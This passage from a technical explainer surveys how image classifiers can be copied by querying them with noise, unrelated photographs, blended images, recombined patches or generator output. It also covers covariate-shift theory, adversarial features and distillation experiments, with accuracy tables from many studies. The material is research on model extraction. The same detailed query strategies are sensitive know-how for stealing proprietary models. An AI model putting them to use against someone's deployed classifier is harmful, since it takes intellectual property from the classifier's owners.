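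These targets had only two convolutional layers, which probably made them easier to copy. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) copied networks a few layers at a time, using noise as the input to each piece, and found that shallow pieces are easier to approximate with noise because they compute simpler functions. Several groups had tried using noise to copy deeper CIFAR-10 classifiers as a whole, but their copies reached only 10% to 15% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%.

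### A shift in the batch-normalisation statistics

Raikwar and Mishra (2022), in *Discovering and Overcoming Limitations of Noise-engineered Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, traced much of this failure to batch normalisation, a step that many networks apply between layers. It rescales the output h of each unit:

$$\hat h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here γ and β are numbers that the network learns, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of h over the current batch of images. The network also keeps running averages of both, and after training it uses these stored values for every new image.

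The stored values suit the training images and can be badly wrong for noise. Suppose a unit with γ = 1 and β = 0 had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images, but has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on noise.

| Unit's output on a noise image | Rescaled with stored statistics | Rescaled with the noise's own statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | −1 |
| 1.0 | −2.00 | 0 |
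| 1.5 | −1.75 | 1 |

With the stored statistics, the ReLU that follows sets all three values to zero, so the copy cannot learn what the unit contributes to the answer. The next layer then also gets unfamiliar inputs, so the error grows from layer to layer. Raikwar and Mishra measured a late layer of their target and found that most units had average activations close to zero on noise.

They fixed this by making the target use the statistics of the current batch of noise, as in the last column. This also makes the small differences between noise images as large as those between ordinary images.

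| Task | Target | Copy from the target's training images | Copy from noise, stored statistics | Copy from noise, noise's own statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 13.2% | 87.1% |
| House numbers | 94.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 74.1% | 1.2% | 65.7% |
| 101 kinds of food | 73.4% | 67.6% | 0.9% | 54.2% |

Getting 87% on CIFAR-10 from pure noise is remarkable, but a copier with black-box access could not do this, because it means changing how the target computes its answers. (Noise had also worked earlier for a copy that started from a rounded version of the target's own weights.)

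The copy still needs a small number of domain images. Its stored statistics come from noise, and its accuracy on real images is close to guessing until someone recalculates those statistics from domain images. Raikwar and Mishra did this for one CIFAR-10 copy with 320 test images, without labels.

Batch normalisation also can't explain why random pixels failed for Copycat if Copycat used the original VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation layers. The explanation that noise lacks variety applies to any convolutional network.

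### Crops of a single photograph

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, made an entire query set from one large picture by cropping, rotating, shearing and recolouring it. They then trained copies on the target's soft labels for these pieces, blending pieces or pasting parts of one into another during training. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 targets below scored 95.4% and 78.1%.

| Source image | CIFAR-10 copy | CIFAR-100 copy |
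|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| Hubble telescope picture of space | 88.2% | 39.7% |
| Bridge | 92.2% | 57.9% |
| City street | 93.1% | 64.9% |
| Animals | 93.3% | 66.1% |

A larger copy reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.8% on CIFAR-100. A copy trained on 10,000 different photographs from CIFAR-10 scored slightly lower on CIFAR-100, at 73.0%. For a classifier of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, copies made from a single image reached 69%.

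The picture of space is the best evidence here for the hypothesis about unrelated images. It contains no animals or vehicles, yet a copy trained on crops of it sorted CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles with 88% accuracy. The animal picture is weaker evidence because it overlaps with the task. Asano and Saeed tried 23 more images and found that densely detailed ones generally worked better.

Even the noise picture gave 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far above the 10% to 15% in other studies, possibly because enlarging and rotating a crop blurs neighbouring pixels together, which gives the noise some structure.

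With hard labels, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.7% to 60.8% on CIFAR-100, and it was still 43.8% on ImageNet. So this method works with black-box access, unlike the correction for batch normalisation. However, a single picture can produce millions of queries, because every altered version of a crop requires a new answer from the target.

### Blended pairs of photographs

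Blending is especially useful when the target returns only hard labels. Mosafi, David and Netanyahu (2019), in *Stealing Knowledge from Protected Deep Neural Networks Using Composite Unlabeled Data*, made each query image from two ImageNet photographs a and b:

$$x = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

The program picks the proportion p at random for each pair. Suppose the target labels photograph a "dog" and photograph b "truck". Neither hard label shows how close its photograph is to the boundary between the classes. But if a blend with 60% dog still gets "dog" and one with 50% gets "truck", the boundary lies between those two blends. Labels for many blends can therefore replace some of the information that soft labels would have given.

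The target was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90.5% accuracy. A copy trained on ordinary photographs reached 87.5% with hard labels and 89.1% with soft labels. A copy trained on blends with hard labels reached 89.6%, so blending improved accuracy more than soft labels did.

However, the blended copy used 100 million queries, a million new blends in each of 100 passes, while the ordinary copies used about 1.2 million, one per photograph. Some of the two-point gain over ordinary hard labels may come from the extra labels alone. The experiment also does not test unrelated subjects, because ImageNet overlaps so much with CIFAR-10.

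### Recombined patches

Photographs of different things often share small parts. Fur on a dog resembles fur on a bear, even if the copier has no picture of a bear. Fang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Mosaicking to Distill*, used this to build more suitable query images out of unsuitable ones. Their method trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images, to do three things:

1. Produce images whose small patches resemble patches of real non-domain photographs. A further network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of patch apart, and the generator learns to fool it.
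2. Produce whole images that the target assigns to a class with high confidence.
3. Produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, so that the copy has something to learn from them.

The table compares this method with ordinary distillation for CIFAR-100 classifiers, with results averaged over five pairs of target and copy. The targets reached 75.4% accuracy, and copies trained on the targets' own images reached 72.3%.

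| Source of non-domain images | Ordinary distillation | Recombined patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| ImageNet, selected images | 43.3% | 67.6% |
| Photographs of places, selected images | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| House numbers | 26.6% | 41.4% |

The group kept only the ImageNet and places photographs on which the target had low confidence, to remove pictures of CIFAR-100's classes. After this filtering, the original photographs were poor queries, but their patches were still good material for making queries.

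Balancing the classes, a standard step in Copycat, made ordinary distillation worse in this test. With the ImageNet images, the average fell from 43.3% to 37.1%. Fang's group suggests that the rare classes contained mostly odd, misclassified images, and that the copy memorised them because they were repeated.

The best patch size shows what the domains had in common. For one pair of networks with CIFAR-10 as the source, patches of 8 or 18 pixels from the 32-pixel-wide images gave 61.0%, compared with 52.2% for single pixels and 51.3% for whole images. Patches of 4 pixels worked best for house numbers, which have less in common with CIFAR-100. Textures and parts of objects therefore carried over better than colours alone or complete scenes.

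The method still worked poorly for fine distinctions. Using photographs of places, it raised the accuracy of a copied bird classifier from 11.1% to 26.1% and a copied dog-breed classifier from 10.2% to 28.0%, while the targets scored 49.4% and 56.7%. It also needs the target's weights, because training the generator requires calculating how each pixel affects the target's output.

### Training a generator without any photographs

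Data-free copying drops the photographs altogether and keeps the third of these aims. In the notation used earlier for fidelity, with f for the target and f̂ for the copy, the basic objective is

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(f(G(z)),\,\hat f(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and D measures how much the two networks' answers differ. Training alternates between updating the generator to produce images on which the networks disagree more and training the copy on the target's answers to those images. The second step reduces the disagreement, so the generator then has to produce new images. Unlike random pixels, these images change in response to the copy's errors.

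With a black-box target, it is hard to work out how to change the generator. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong et al., 2020) estimates the change by moving an image slightly in a random direction and querying the target again. If the disagreement rises from 0.300 to 0.302 after a step of 0.001, the slope in that direction is 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2, so the generator should move its images that way. This simple version needs soft labels, because a hard label rarely changes over such a small step.

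The extra probing takes many queries. Truong's group allowed 2 million to copy a classifier of house numbers, and the copy reached 95.2% accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 classifier they allowed 20 million, 400 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set.

*CaBaGe* (2024) improved on this by using several generators, balancing the classes they produce, and selecting which images to send. With soft labels, its copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier scored 76.0%, compared with 77.5% for the target. When the target returned only hard labels, *CaBaGe* outperformed an earlier data-free method by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100.

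If the copier has the target's weights, strange images can still work very well. *CAE-DFKD* (2025) describes its generator's images as ambiguous and low quality, but even the basic version of its method produced a copy with 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Many methods of this kind also make the generated images match the batch-normalisation statistics stored in the target. Those statistics are averages over the target's training images, so matching them gives the copy a little information about the domain. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026) points out that newer designs, such as vision transformers, don't store such averages, and that existing methods perform much worse on those designs.

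### Images made to resemble the domain

An attack that uses a ready-made image generator needs far fewer queries. Oliynyk and colleagues produced the 45,000 artificial images in their CIFAR-10 comparison with Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes pictures from written descriptions. They also used the images and hard labels to copy two weaker targets, with accuracies of 93.6% and 91.8%. Those copies scored 77.1% and 78.9%, compared with 73.8% for the copy of the stronger target.

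Each copy took less than 1/400 of the queries that Truong's group allowed for CIFAR-10, but the two experiments test different things. Stable Diffusion had learned what dogs and trucks look like from an enormous collection of real pictures, and the copier had to know that the target classified such things. The target received no real photographs, but the generated images still contained a lot of information about the domain. The result shows how easily generated images can replace domain photographs, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a classifier can be copied without domain knowledge.

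The generated images were realistic but apparently too uniform. The copy of the best target scored 97.7% on held-out generated images, compared with 73.8% on real ones. Increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 45,000 raised its accuracy on real images by less than two points. Anyone who tested the copy only on generated images would greatly overestimate its accuracy on real ones.

### What photographs contribute

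Frank and Davis (2024) compare natural and artificial queries most directly, in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*. They trained copies on the soft labels of six targets, using at most 50,000 images from each source. Two of the sources contained only abstract images. One used shaders, small programs that draw coloured patterns and textures. The other, "leaves", consisted of randomly placed circles, squares and triangles in flat colours.

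| Target's task | Target's training images | ImageNet without shared classes | Food photographs | Shaders | Leaves | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.4% | 76.7% | 71.5% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 22.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 67.1% | 59.4% | 40.1% | 56.9% | 28.0% | 5.4% |
| Aircraft models | 89.6% | 83.9% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 40.7% | 1.1% |
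| Pet breeds | 86.8% | 85.0% | 60.9% | 72.6% | 42.2% | 3.4% |
| Satellite pictures | 98.6% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 54.6% |

The query images do not have to be natural photographs, since shaders worked better than food photographs on five of the six tasks. Natural photographs also don't guarantee a good copy. When Frank and Davis used pictures of aircraft to copy the CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy scored only 11.4%.

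The aircraft pictures failed mainly because they produced too few different labels. Frank and Davis measure this with relative entropy, which is 1 if every class gets the same number of images and 0 if one class gets them all:

$$\frac{-\sum_k q_k \log q_k}{\log K}$$

Here K is the number of classes and q_k is the share of images that the target puts in class k. The worst query set for CIFAR-10 scored 0.116, which is about as uneven as giving 96% of the images one label and dividing the rest among the other nine. Shaders scored 0.939. After the group adversarially altered the aircraft pictures to push them across the target's boundaries, the copy's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 88.1%.

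The images within each class also have to differ from one another. For pet breeds, the leaf images spread more evenly across the labels than the food photographs did, but they gave a much worse copy. The effect is easy to see in a small digit classifier whose two-dimensional feature space can be plotted directly. Shader images reached the regions of all ten digits and gave a copy with 92.9% accuracy, while CIFAR-10 photographs reached only some of the regions and gave a copy with 38.8% accuracy.

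The ImageNet column also includes a test missing from the Copycat experiments, which never removed the shared classes from the query set for everyday objects. Frank and Davis removed them for CIFAR-10, and the copy still scored 94.7%, compared with 94.8% from the shared classes alone. This is much stronger evidence that an object classifier can be copied without pictures of the objects it classifies, at least with soft labels.

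Their 76.7% for CIFAR-100 is much higher than the 50.9% that Fang's group got from ordinary distillation into a copy of the same design. But Fang's group had removed every image that the target was confident about, which probably excluded many useful images along with the pictures of CIFAR-100's classes. The training methods also differed.

Abstract patterns also have drawbacks. Without alterations or blending, the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copy made from shaders fell from 94.0% to 31.8%, while a copy made from the target's own images still reached 87.3%. With alterations, the target has to label a new version of every image in each of 400 passes, which would take a black-box copier 20 million queries, the same as Truong's budget for CIFAR-10. Shaders also did much worse with stronger targets. Copies of two newer pet classifiers scored 32.8% and 26.0%, although longer training helped in the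 one case the group tried.

*IDeaL* (Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus, August 2026) tried to create variety directly. It started from patterns of overlapping shapes similar to "leaves" and changed their pixels so that the targets' internal activations differed as much as possible, both between patches of one image and between images. The targets were four vision transformers, to which the study had full access.

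| Query images | Accuracy with 1,000 images | Accuracy with 1 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| Overlapping shapes | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| Overlapping shapes, optimised for variety | 74.1% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 72.6% | 83.2% |

These are accuracies on ImageNet. The group trained the last layer of each copy on features from real images, so only the rest of the network learned from artificial ones. With 1,000 images, the optimised patterns gave slightly higher accuracy than photographs. With a million, photographs were clearly better, because additional photographs kept adding far more new information than additional patterns did.

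Photographs are practical query images because they contain many combinations of edges, textures, shapes and lighting, which activate many of a target's features without anyone having to design the images. The same photographs also work against any target, whereas a generator has to be trained for each one and usually needs many more queries.

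## Why can labels on unrelated images teach a network its task?

A target with only two weights is enough to show how answers from far outside the domain can determine what happens inside it. Let it compute the score

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2$$

and answer "happiness" if z is positive and "sadness" if z is negative. All the faces lie near the point (−1, −3). The copier has no faces but knows that the score has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and queries two distant points. At (5, 1) the target returns 9, and at (1, 4) it returns −2:

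$$5w_1 + w_2 = 9, \qquad w_1 + 4w_2 = -2$$

Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 satisfy both equations, so the copy now equals the target everywhere. At (−1, −3) both give a score of 1, which means "happiness".

Suppose the copier had queried (1, 1) and (3, 3) instead, and received 1 and 3. Both answers give the same equation, w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (2, −1) fit, but so do (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and infinitely many others. Training that starts from zero keeps the two weights equal, because every update adds a multiple of a query point and both query points have equal coordinates. It therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), the fit with the smallest w₁² + w₂². This copy matches the target on both queries, but at (−1, −3) it scores −2 and answers "sadness".

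The second pair of queries failed because it varied in only one direction; it was no farther from the faces than the first pair. Adding a little variation in the other direction doesn't help much. With (1, 1) and (3, 3.1), the exact scores of 1 and 2.9 would be enough in principle, but if the target rounds 2.9 to 3, the copier arrives at weights of (1, 0) and again gets the face wrong. With the original pair, an error of the same size (9.1 instead of 9) changes the copy's score at the face only from 1 to 0.995.

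A hard label shows only which side of the boundary a query is on. The weights (1, −1) and (2, −1) both give "happiness" at (5, 1) and "sadness" at (1, 4). To narrow down the weights, the copier needs queries close to the boundary, though these can still be far from the faces. The target assigns "happiness" to (100, 190) and "sadness" to (100, 210). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes a label, so the copier can set w₂ to −1, and w₁ must then be between 1.9 and 2.1 to match these two labels. Any value in that range gives the correct label at (−1, −3).

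### A unit that no query switches on

Real networks are not linear. Add a single ReLU unit to the target:

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 - 2)$$

The unit outputs zero wherever both coordinates are positive, so the labels in the examples above stay the same. At (−1, −3) it outputs 2, and the score falls from 1 to −1. The target now labels this face "sadness", but a copier who sends only positive coordinates would still conclude that the label is "happiness".

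Giving the copy a similar unit would not help. If the unit outputs zero for every query, small changes to its weights don't affect the penalty, so training doesn't change them. The unit's effect on faces then depends on its starting weights.

The unit switches on across half the plane, so a query far from the faces can reveal it. At (−10, 2), the target returns −28, while the linear formula gives −22. The queries therefore do not have to resemble faces, as long as they activate the units that matter for faces. This is consistent with Raikwar and Mishra's experiments, where noise failed and most units in a late layer stayed almost inactive. Frank and Davis compare copying to sampling a signal, where too few samples leave parts of the signal undetermined.

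### Copying as learning under covariate shift

Covariate shift occurs when a learner is trained on inputs from one distribution and used on inputs from another, while the rule that assigns the labels stays the same. In most applications this sameness is an assumption, but copying guarantees it, because the target labels the queries and fidelity measures how closely the copy matches that same target on domain images.

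The standard bound for learning in one domain and working in another comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two classes. Write Q for the distribution of the query images, P for the distribution of the domain images, h for the copy, and H for the set of all classifiers that the copy's design could become with some choice of weights. Leaving aside a correction for the finite number of images, the bound is

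$$\varepsilon_P(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_Q(h) + \tfrac12\, d(Q,P) + \lambda$$

with

$$d(Q,P) = 2\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\Pr_Q[h_1\neq h_2]-\Pr_P[h_1\neq h_2]\Big|, \qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_Q(h')+\varepsilon_P(h')\big]$$

- ε_P(h) is the share of domain images on which the copy disagrees with the labeller. Here the labeller is the target, so this is 1 minus the fidelity.
- ε_Q(h) is the same share for query images. Training reduces it.
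- d(Q, P) is the divergence. It takes the two classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement differs most between query images and domain images, and doubles that difference, so it can be at most 2.
- λ is the smallest combined error that any single classifier in H can achieve on the two kinds of image.

λ is small because the target labels both kinds of image. If the copy's design can represent the target exactly, λ is zero, because an exact copy would match the target's labels on both kinds. If someone had labelled the bus photographs by tossing a coin, no classifier could have predicted those labels better than chance, and λ would be at least one half.

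The divergence remains, and for deep networks it is close to its maximum. The two targets above, with and without the ReLU unit, agree on every query with positive coordinates and disagree at the face. If all the faces are at that point, this one pair makes the divergence 2, and the bound then allows the copy to be wrong on every face. This holds even if training would never produce such a pair, because the definition of divergence covers every classifier that the design could represent.

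Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If it misclassifies a share a of one collection and b of the other, the divergence is at least 2(1 − a − b). The detector that Atli and colleagues built recognised 93% of both the bird images and the ImageNet photographs, which gives 2 × (1 − 0.14) = 1.72. If a network of the copy's design could separate the collections as well as the detector did, the bound on how often the copy disagrees with its target on bird pictures could be no lower than 86%. But two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their accuracies of 70.9% and 77.2% show that they disagreed on at most 52%. The comparison is rough, because the theory covers two classes and the bird task had 200, but it shows that the bound is nearly worthless when a network can easily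 tell the collections apart, even though that difference hardly matters for copying.

The correction for finite samples is even worse. It grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can divide into two classes in every possible way. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that for deep networks this number exceeds the size of the training set. With a VC dimension of 3 million and 3 million images from each distribution, the correction alone is more than 20, while the share being bounded cannot exceed 1.

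*Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026), a paper on language models, cites a theoretical result closer to the linear example. The result, from Ge and colleagues in 2024, covers models with a fixed number of weights that can represent the true rule. For these models, the difficulty depends on the Fisher information of the training and test distributions, not on whether the training inputs cover the region of the test inputs. Fisher information measures how precisely labels on a distribution's inputs determine the weights. The queries (5, 1) and (1, 4) give information about both weights, while (1, 1) and (3, 3) give information only about their sum. The theory does not fit deep networks neatly, because many different weight settings give the same classifier.

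Recent experiments confirm that a good teacher does not make up for missing training images. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) found that distilling from a robust teacher raised the student's overall performance, but the student still did poorly on groups of images absent from its training data. The paper addresses this by generating new images on which teacher and student disagree, which amounts to looking for units that the earlier images never activated.

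The reliability of the labels is a separate problem. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), earlier research had not directly examined whether a teacher's labels remain useful when the teacher receives blended images from outside its training distribution.

### Images with the wrong labels

The theory treats a label on a bus as information about the target, whether or not the label is true. An experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, shows how far this can go. They built a training set in which almost every image appeared to have the wrong label:

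1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image.
3. Change the image very slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the new class.
4. Train a new network on the altered images with their new labels.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

One version of the experiment chose the new classes at random, and the other used a fixed rule that might, for example, relabel every dog as a cat. The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes of animal.

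| Training images for the new network | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising, because that network must have learned mainly from the slight changes to the images. If it had learned from their visible content, it would have called dogs cats and got almost every test image wrong, but it did far better than guessing.

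Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two kinds of feature. A feature is any function that turns an image into a number, and it is useful if that number correlates with the true class. A useful feature is robust, such as the shape of a dog's head, if the correlation remains after small changes meant to fool a classifier. It is non-robust if such changes can reverse the correlation. An altered picture of a dog keeps the robust features of a dog but has the non-robust features of a cat. Since the new network could recognise unaltered cats, unaltered pictures of cats must have those non-robust features too, even though people can't see them.

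The version with random labels is weaker evidence for this explanation. Making an image look slightly more like a cat to the classifier can also strengthen its visible cat features a little. Engstrom and colleagues accept that a new network could learn from this leakage. The fixed rule guards against this because it makes the visible features strongly associated with the wrong class.

These images came from the problem domain, and someone with full access to the first classifier had altered them. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn the task correctly from labels that look wrong, but it does not test whether one can learn from unrelated photographs.

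### How a faint pattern can outweigh everything else

A theoretical study of the same effect replaces the natural images with noise. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse a network with one hidden layer and two classes, +1 and −1, whose training images are nearly at right angles to one another. For such images the network's decision boundary is linear. The change that pushes an image most effectively towards class y is then

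$$\eta = \varepsilon\, y\, v, \qquad v = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\lVert \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k \big\rVert}$$

The xₖ are the training images, yₖ their classes, λₖ positive weights, and ε the size of the change. η is a faint mixture of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted, though it looks like noise to a person. With two equally weighted training images, (1, 0) in class +1 and (0, 1) in class −1, v is (0.71, −0.71).

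Now we take many images of pure noise, give each a random class, and add the matching change. When we multiply each image by its class and add up the results, the noise mostly cancels because it is unrelated to the classes, but the changes accumulate because y times η is εv for both classes. With 10,000 images, the total change grows 10,000-fold and the total noise only about 100-fold. Kumano and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a network trained on these images can therefore learn v and classify natural images without having seen one.

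A copier with black-box access cannot add such changes, because that requires the target's weights. But a weaker version of the effect occurs with unaltered queries. A linear target puts an image in class +1 because the image happens to contain slightly more of the target's pattern, and averaging over many queries reveals that pattern. If the pixels are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, multiplying each image by its class and averaging the results gives a vector that points exactly along the target's weights. Photographs have strong patterns of their own that distort this average, so recovering the weights from them requires training rather than averaging.

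### Is it distillation?

The slight changes to the images turned out to be unnecessary. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. Wallace then used it to label all 50,000 training images, discarded those it labelled correctly, and trained a new network from random weights on the remaining 18,768. These images were unaltered and all wrongly labelled, yet the new network scored 49.7% on the test set.

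Wallace concludes that this experiment and the one with altered images are both cases of distillation. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about that network even when they are all wrong. A toy example supports this reading, though it is very small. Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, trained a small network to reproduce them, and shifted the points just enough to change its predictions. A second network trained on the shifted points and the changed predictions classified 23 of the original 32 correctly, where guessing would average 16. Because the original labels were random, the second network had no real pattern to discover and could only have learned the first one's decision boundary.

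Engstrom and colleagues reply that they mean much the same thing, since the new network learns the features the first one uses. They suggest that a half-trained classifier may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". The wrong label is still informative, because a new network trained on it also learns to connect green with frogs, which is often right for the test images.

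The two sides disagree on whether enough answers from the target will always reproduce it. Enough answers will reproduce a linear target if the queries vary enough. For deep networks, Engstrom and colleagues cite an earlier attempt that failed to reconstruct a standard classifier from its answers to random noise. They also cite *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which constructs adversarial examples that fool one network but not others and do not teach a new network to classify, even though their labels agree with the first network's answers. Agreement with the target is therefore not enough, and it matters which of the target's features the images activate. The queries (1, 1) and (3, 3) failed for a similar reason.

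### Clothing that teaches digits

Clothing and digits have much less in common than the CIFAR-10 images in those experiments do. Wallace trained a classifier of handwritten digits to 99.1% accuracy and had it label Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these hard labels scored 91.0% on real digits. It scored 94.5% when Wallace first adjusted the pictures to the average brightness and contrast of the digits, which gave the new network a little information about the domain.

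The copy in the first case was trained without soft labels or pretraining, so it is one of the few direct tests of reading (c), that the target's labels on non-domain images are enough on their own. The copy succeeded, although the task was easy.

Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, used the same two collections but gave the copy the target's raw scores. They also used two network designs, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

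| Target | Copy | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 99.5% | 96.2% |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 97.7% | 84.0% |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 99.5% | 68.6% |

The fully connected copy did much worse with the better target. It was smaller than the convolutional copy but still large enough for the task, since it reached 98.2% after further training on digits. It probably did worse because it extended the answers for clothes to digits differently from its convolutional target. This supports one of the premises that the original argument from adversarial examples left out, that the copy must generalise roughly as the target does.

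The convolutional copy also did better than the fully connected one when the target was fully connected, so matching designs cannot fully explain its advantage. A convolutional filter that learns to detect a stroke on the edge of a sleeve will also detect that stroke anywhere in a digit, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn it separately for each position.

On harder tasks, the copies scored about 4 to 16 points below their targets. A copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 79.5% when trained on CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 84.7% for its target. With OpenImages photographs, a copy of a Caltech classifier scored 64.0% against its target's 68.2%, and two copies of an ImageNet classifier scored 55.6% and 59.5% against 72.0%. The OpenImages photographs show many of the same subjects as the Caltech and ImageNet tasks, so the results for digits are better evidence about unrelated images.

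### What a copy inherits beyond its training images

If labels on some images determine much of a network's behaviour on others, a copy should resemble its target even on kinds of image it never trained on. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested this by comparing distilled students with independent students trained only on true labels.

In one test, the group trained all the networks on ImageNet photographs, then measured how often student and teacher agreed on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and other modified pictures. Distillation raised agreement in almost every case. With one pair of network designs, some distillation methods raised agreement on edge drawings from 12% to 30% or more. Distillation made little difference on ordinary photographs, where students trained independently already agreed with the teacher at least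 75% of the time.

Another test used a teacher that had learned to ignore colour changes. It gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured version 92.5% of the time. Independent students did so 71.3% of the time, and students that matched the teacher's soft labels did so 82.1% of the time, although no student had trained on recoloured images. The soft-label students' figure was considerably lower when their teacher had not learned to ignore colour, so they had inherited something specific to the teacher.

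In the test most similar to copying, the teacher learned from plain grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto pieces of photographs, while the students trained only on the plain grey digits. The group then compared two networks' decision boundaries by drawing a plane through three images and measuring how much the regions that the networks assign to each class overlap. A score of 1 means complete overlap.

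| Test images | Independent student | Student trained with soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grey digits | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Digits on pieces of photographs | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The teacher's answers to grey digits therefore helped determine the student's behaviour on coloured ones, but the boundaries were much less similar on the unseen kinds of image than on grey digits. The students had also trained on true labels as well as the teacher's, and grey digits are far closer to coloured digits than buses are to faces. The study supports the mechanism but does not show that it extends to copying with unrelated photographs.

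### Three explanations and what they predict

The analysis of covariate shift explains when answers outside the domain can determine behaviour inside it, but not what photographs and domain images share that makes this happen. Researchers have proposed three explanations, with different predictions.

| What carries the task across | What one should then find |
|---|---|
| Low-level features that both kinds of image share, such as edges and textures | Small pieces of the query images matter more than their subjects, and copying the target's earlier layers helps |
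| Predictive patterns that people cannot see | Images teach the task even when their visible content contradicts the label, and copies inherit the target's adversarial weaknesses |
| The target's sense of which classes resemble one another | Soft labels work much better than hard ones |

The patch experiments by Fang and colleagues support the idea that unrelated images share low-level features with the target's domain, since images recombined from small patches gave much better copies than whole photographs. When they also trained copies to match the target's activations in intermediate layers, the average accuracy of CIFAR-100 copies rose from 43.3% to 50.8% with ImageNet photographs, and from 38.2% to 45.5% with photographs of places. In the one case where they matched the layer just before the final scores, with CIFAR-10 pictures, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 61.1%. One would expect this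 difference between layers if unrelated images share edges and textures with the domain but not whole objects.

Shared visible features cannot explain how networks learned from dogs relabelled as cats, because those features pointed to the wrong class. The explanation based on invisible patterns was proposed for that result. It also fits a finding by Ojha and colleagues, who tested students on adversarial images that had fooled a teacher. The images fooled an independent student 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. In a control with another teacher, there was no such gap for images designed to fool an unrelated network. The effect is small, though, and it did not appear when the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a convolutional network. It is also unknown how much of these patterns an unaltered photograph contains.

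Menghani and Ravi favour the third explanation. In their example, a classifier of dog breeds is given a picture of an Arctic wolf. It assigns a high probability to "husky" and low ones to breeds that look nothing like a wolf, and the copy learns from this how the breeds are related. A test by Frank and Davis suggests that these probabilities help but are not essential. When they replaced soft labels with hard ones, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 copy trained on abstract shader patterns fell from 94.0% to 91.7%, while that of a copy trained on the target's own images stayed at about 96%. The loss can be far larger when there are many similar classes, as it was for the hard-label copy of the bird classifier. A hard label still retains some information about similarity, since the wolf is labelled a husky rather than a poodle.

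All three could be true at once, and their relative importance could vary with the task. Copying two targets with the same unrelated photographs would help separate them, if one target is an ordinary classifier and the other is trained to resist adversarial changes. The second target should rely much less on patterns that people cannot see. If those patterns carry most of the information, its copy should have clearly lower fidelity than the ordinary classifier's copy. The two copies should have about the same fidelity if the information is mostly in shared edges and textures.

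## How much depends on the weights from which the copy and the target start?

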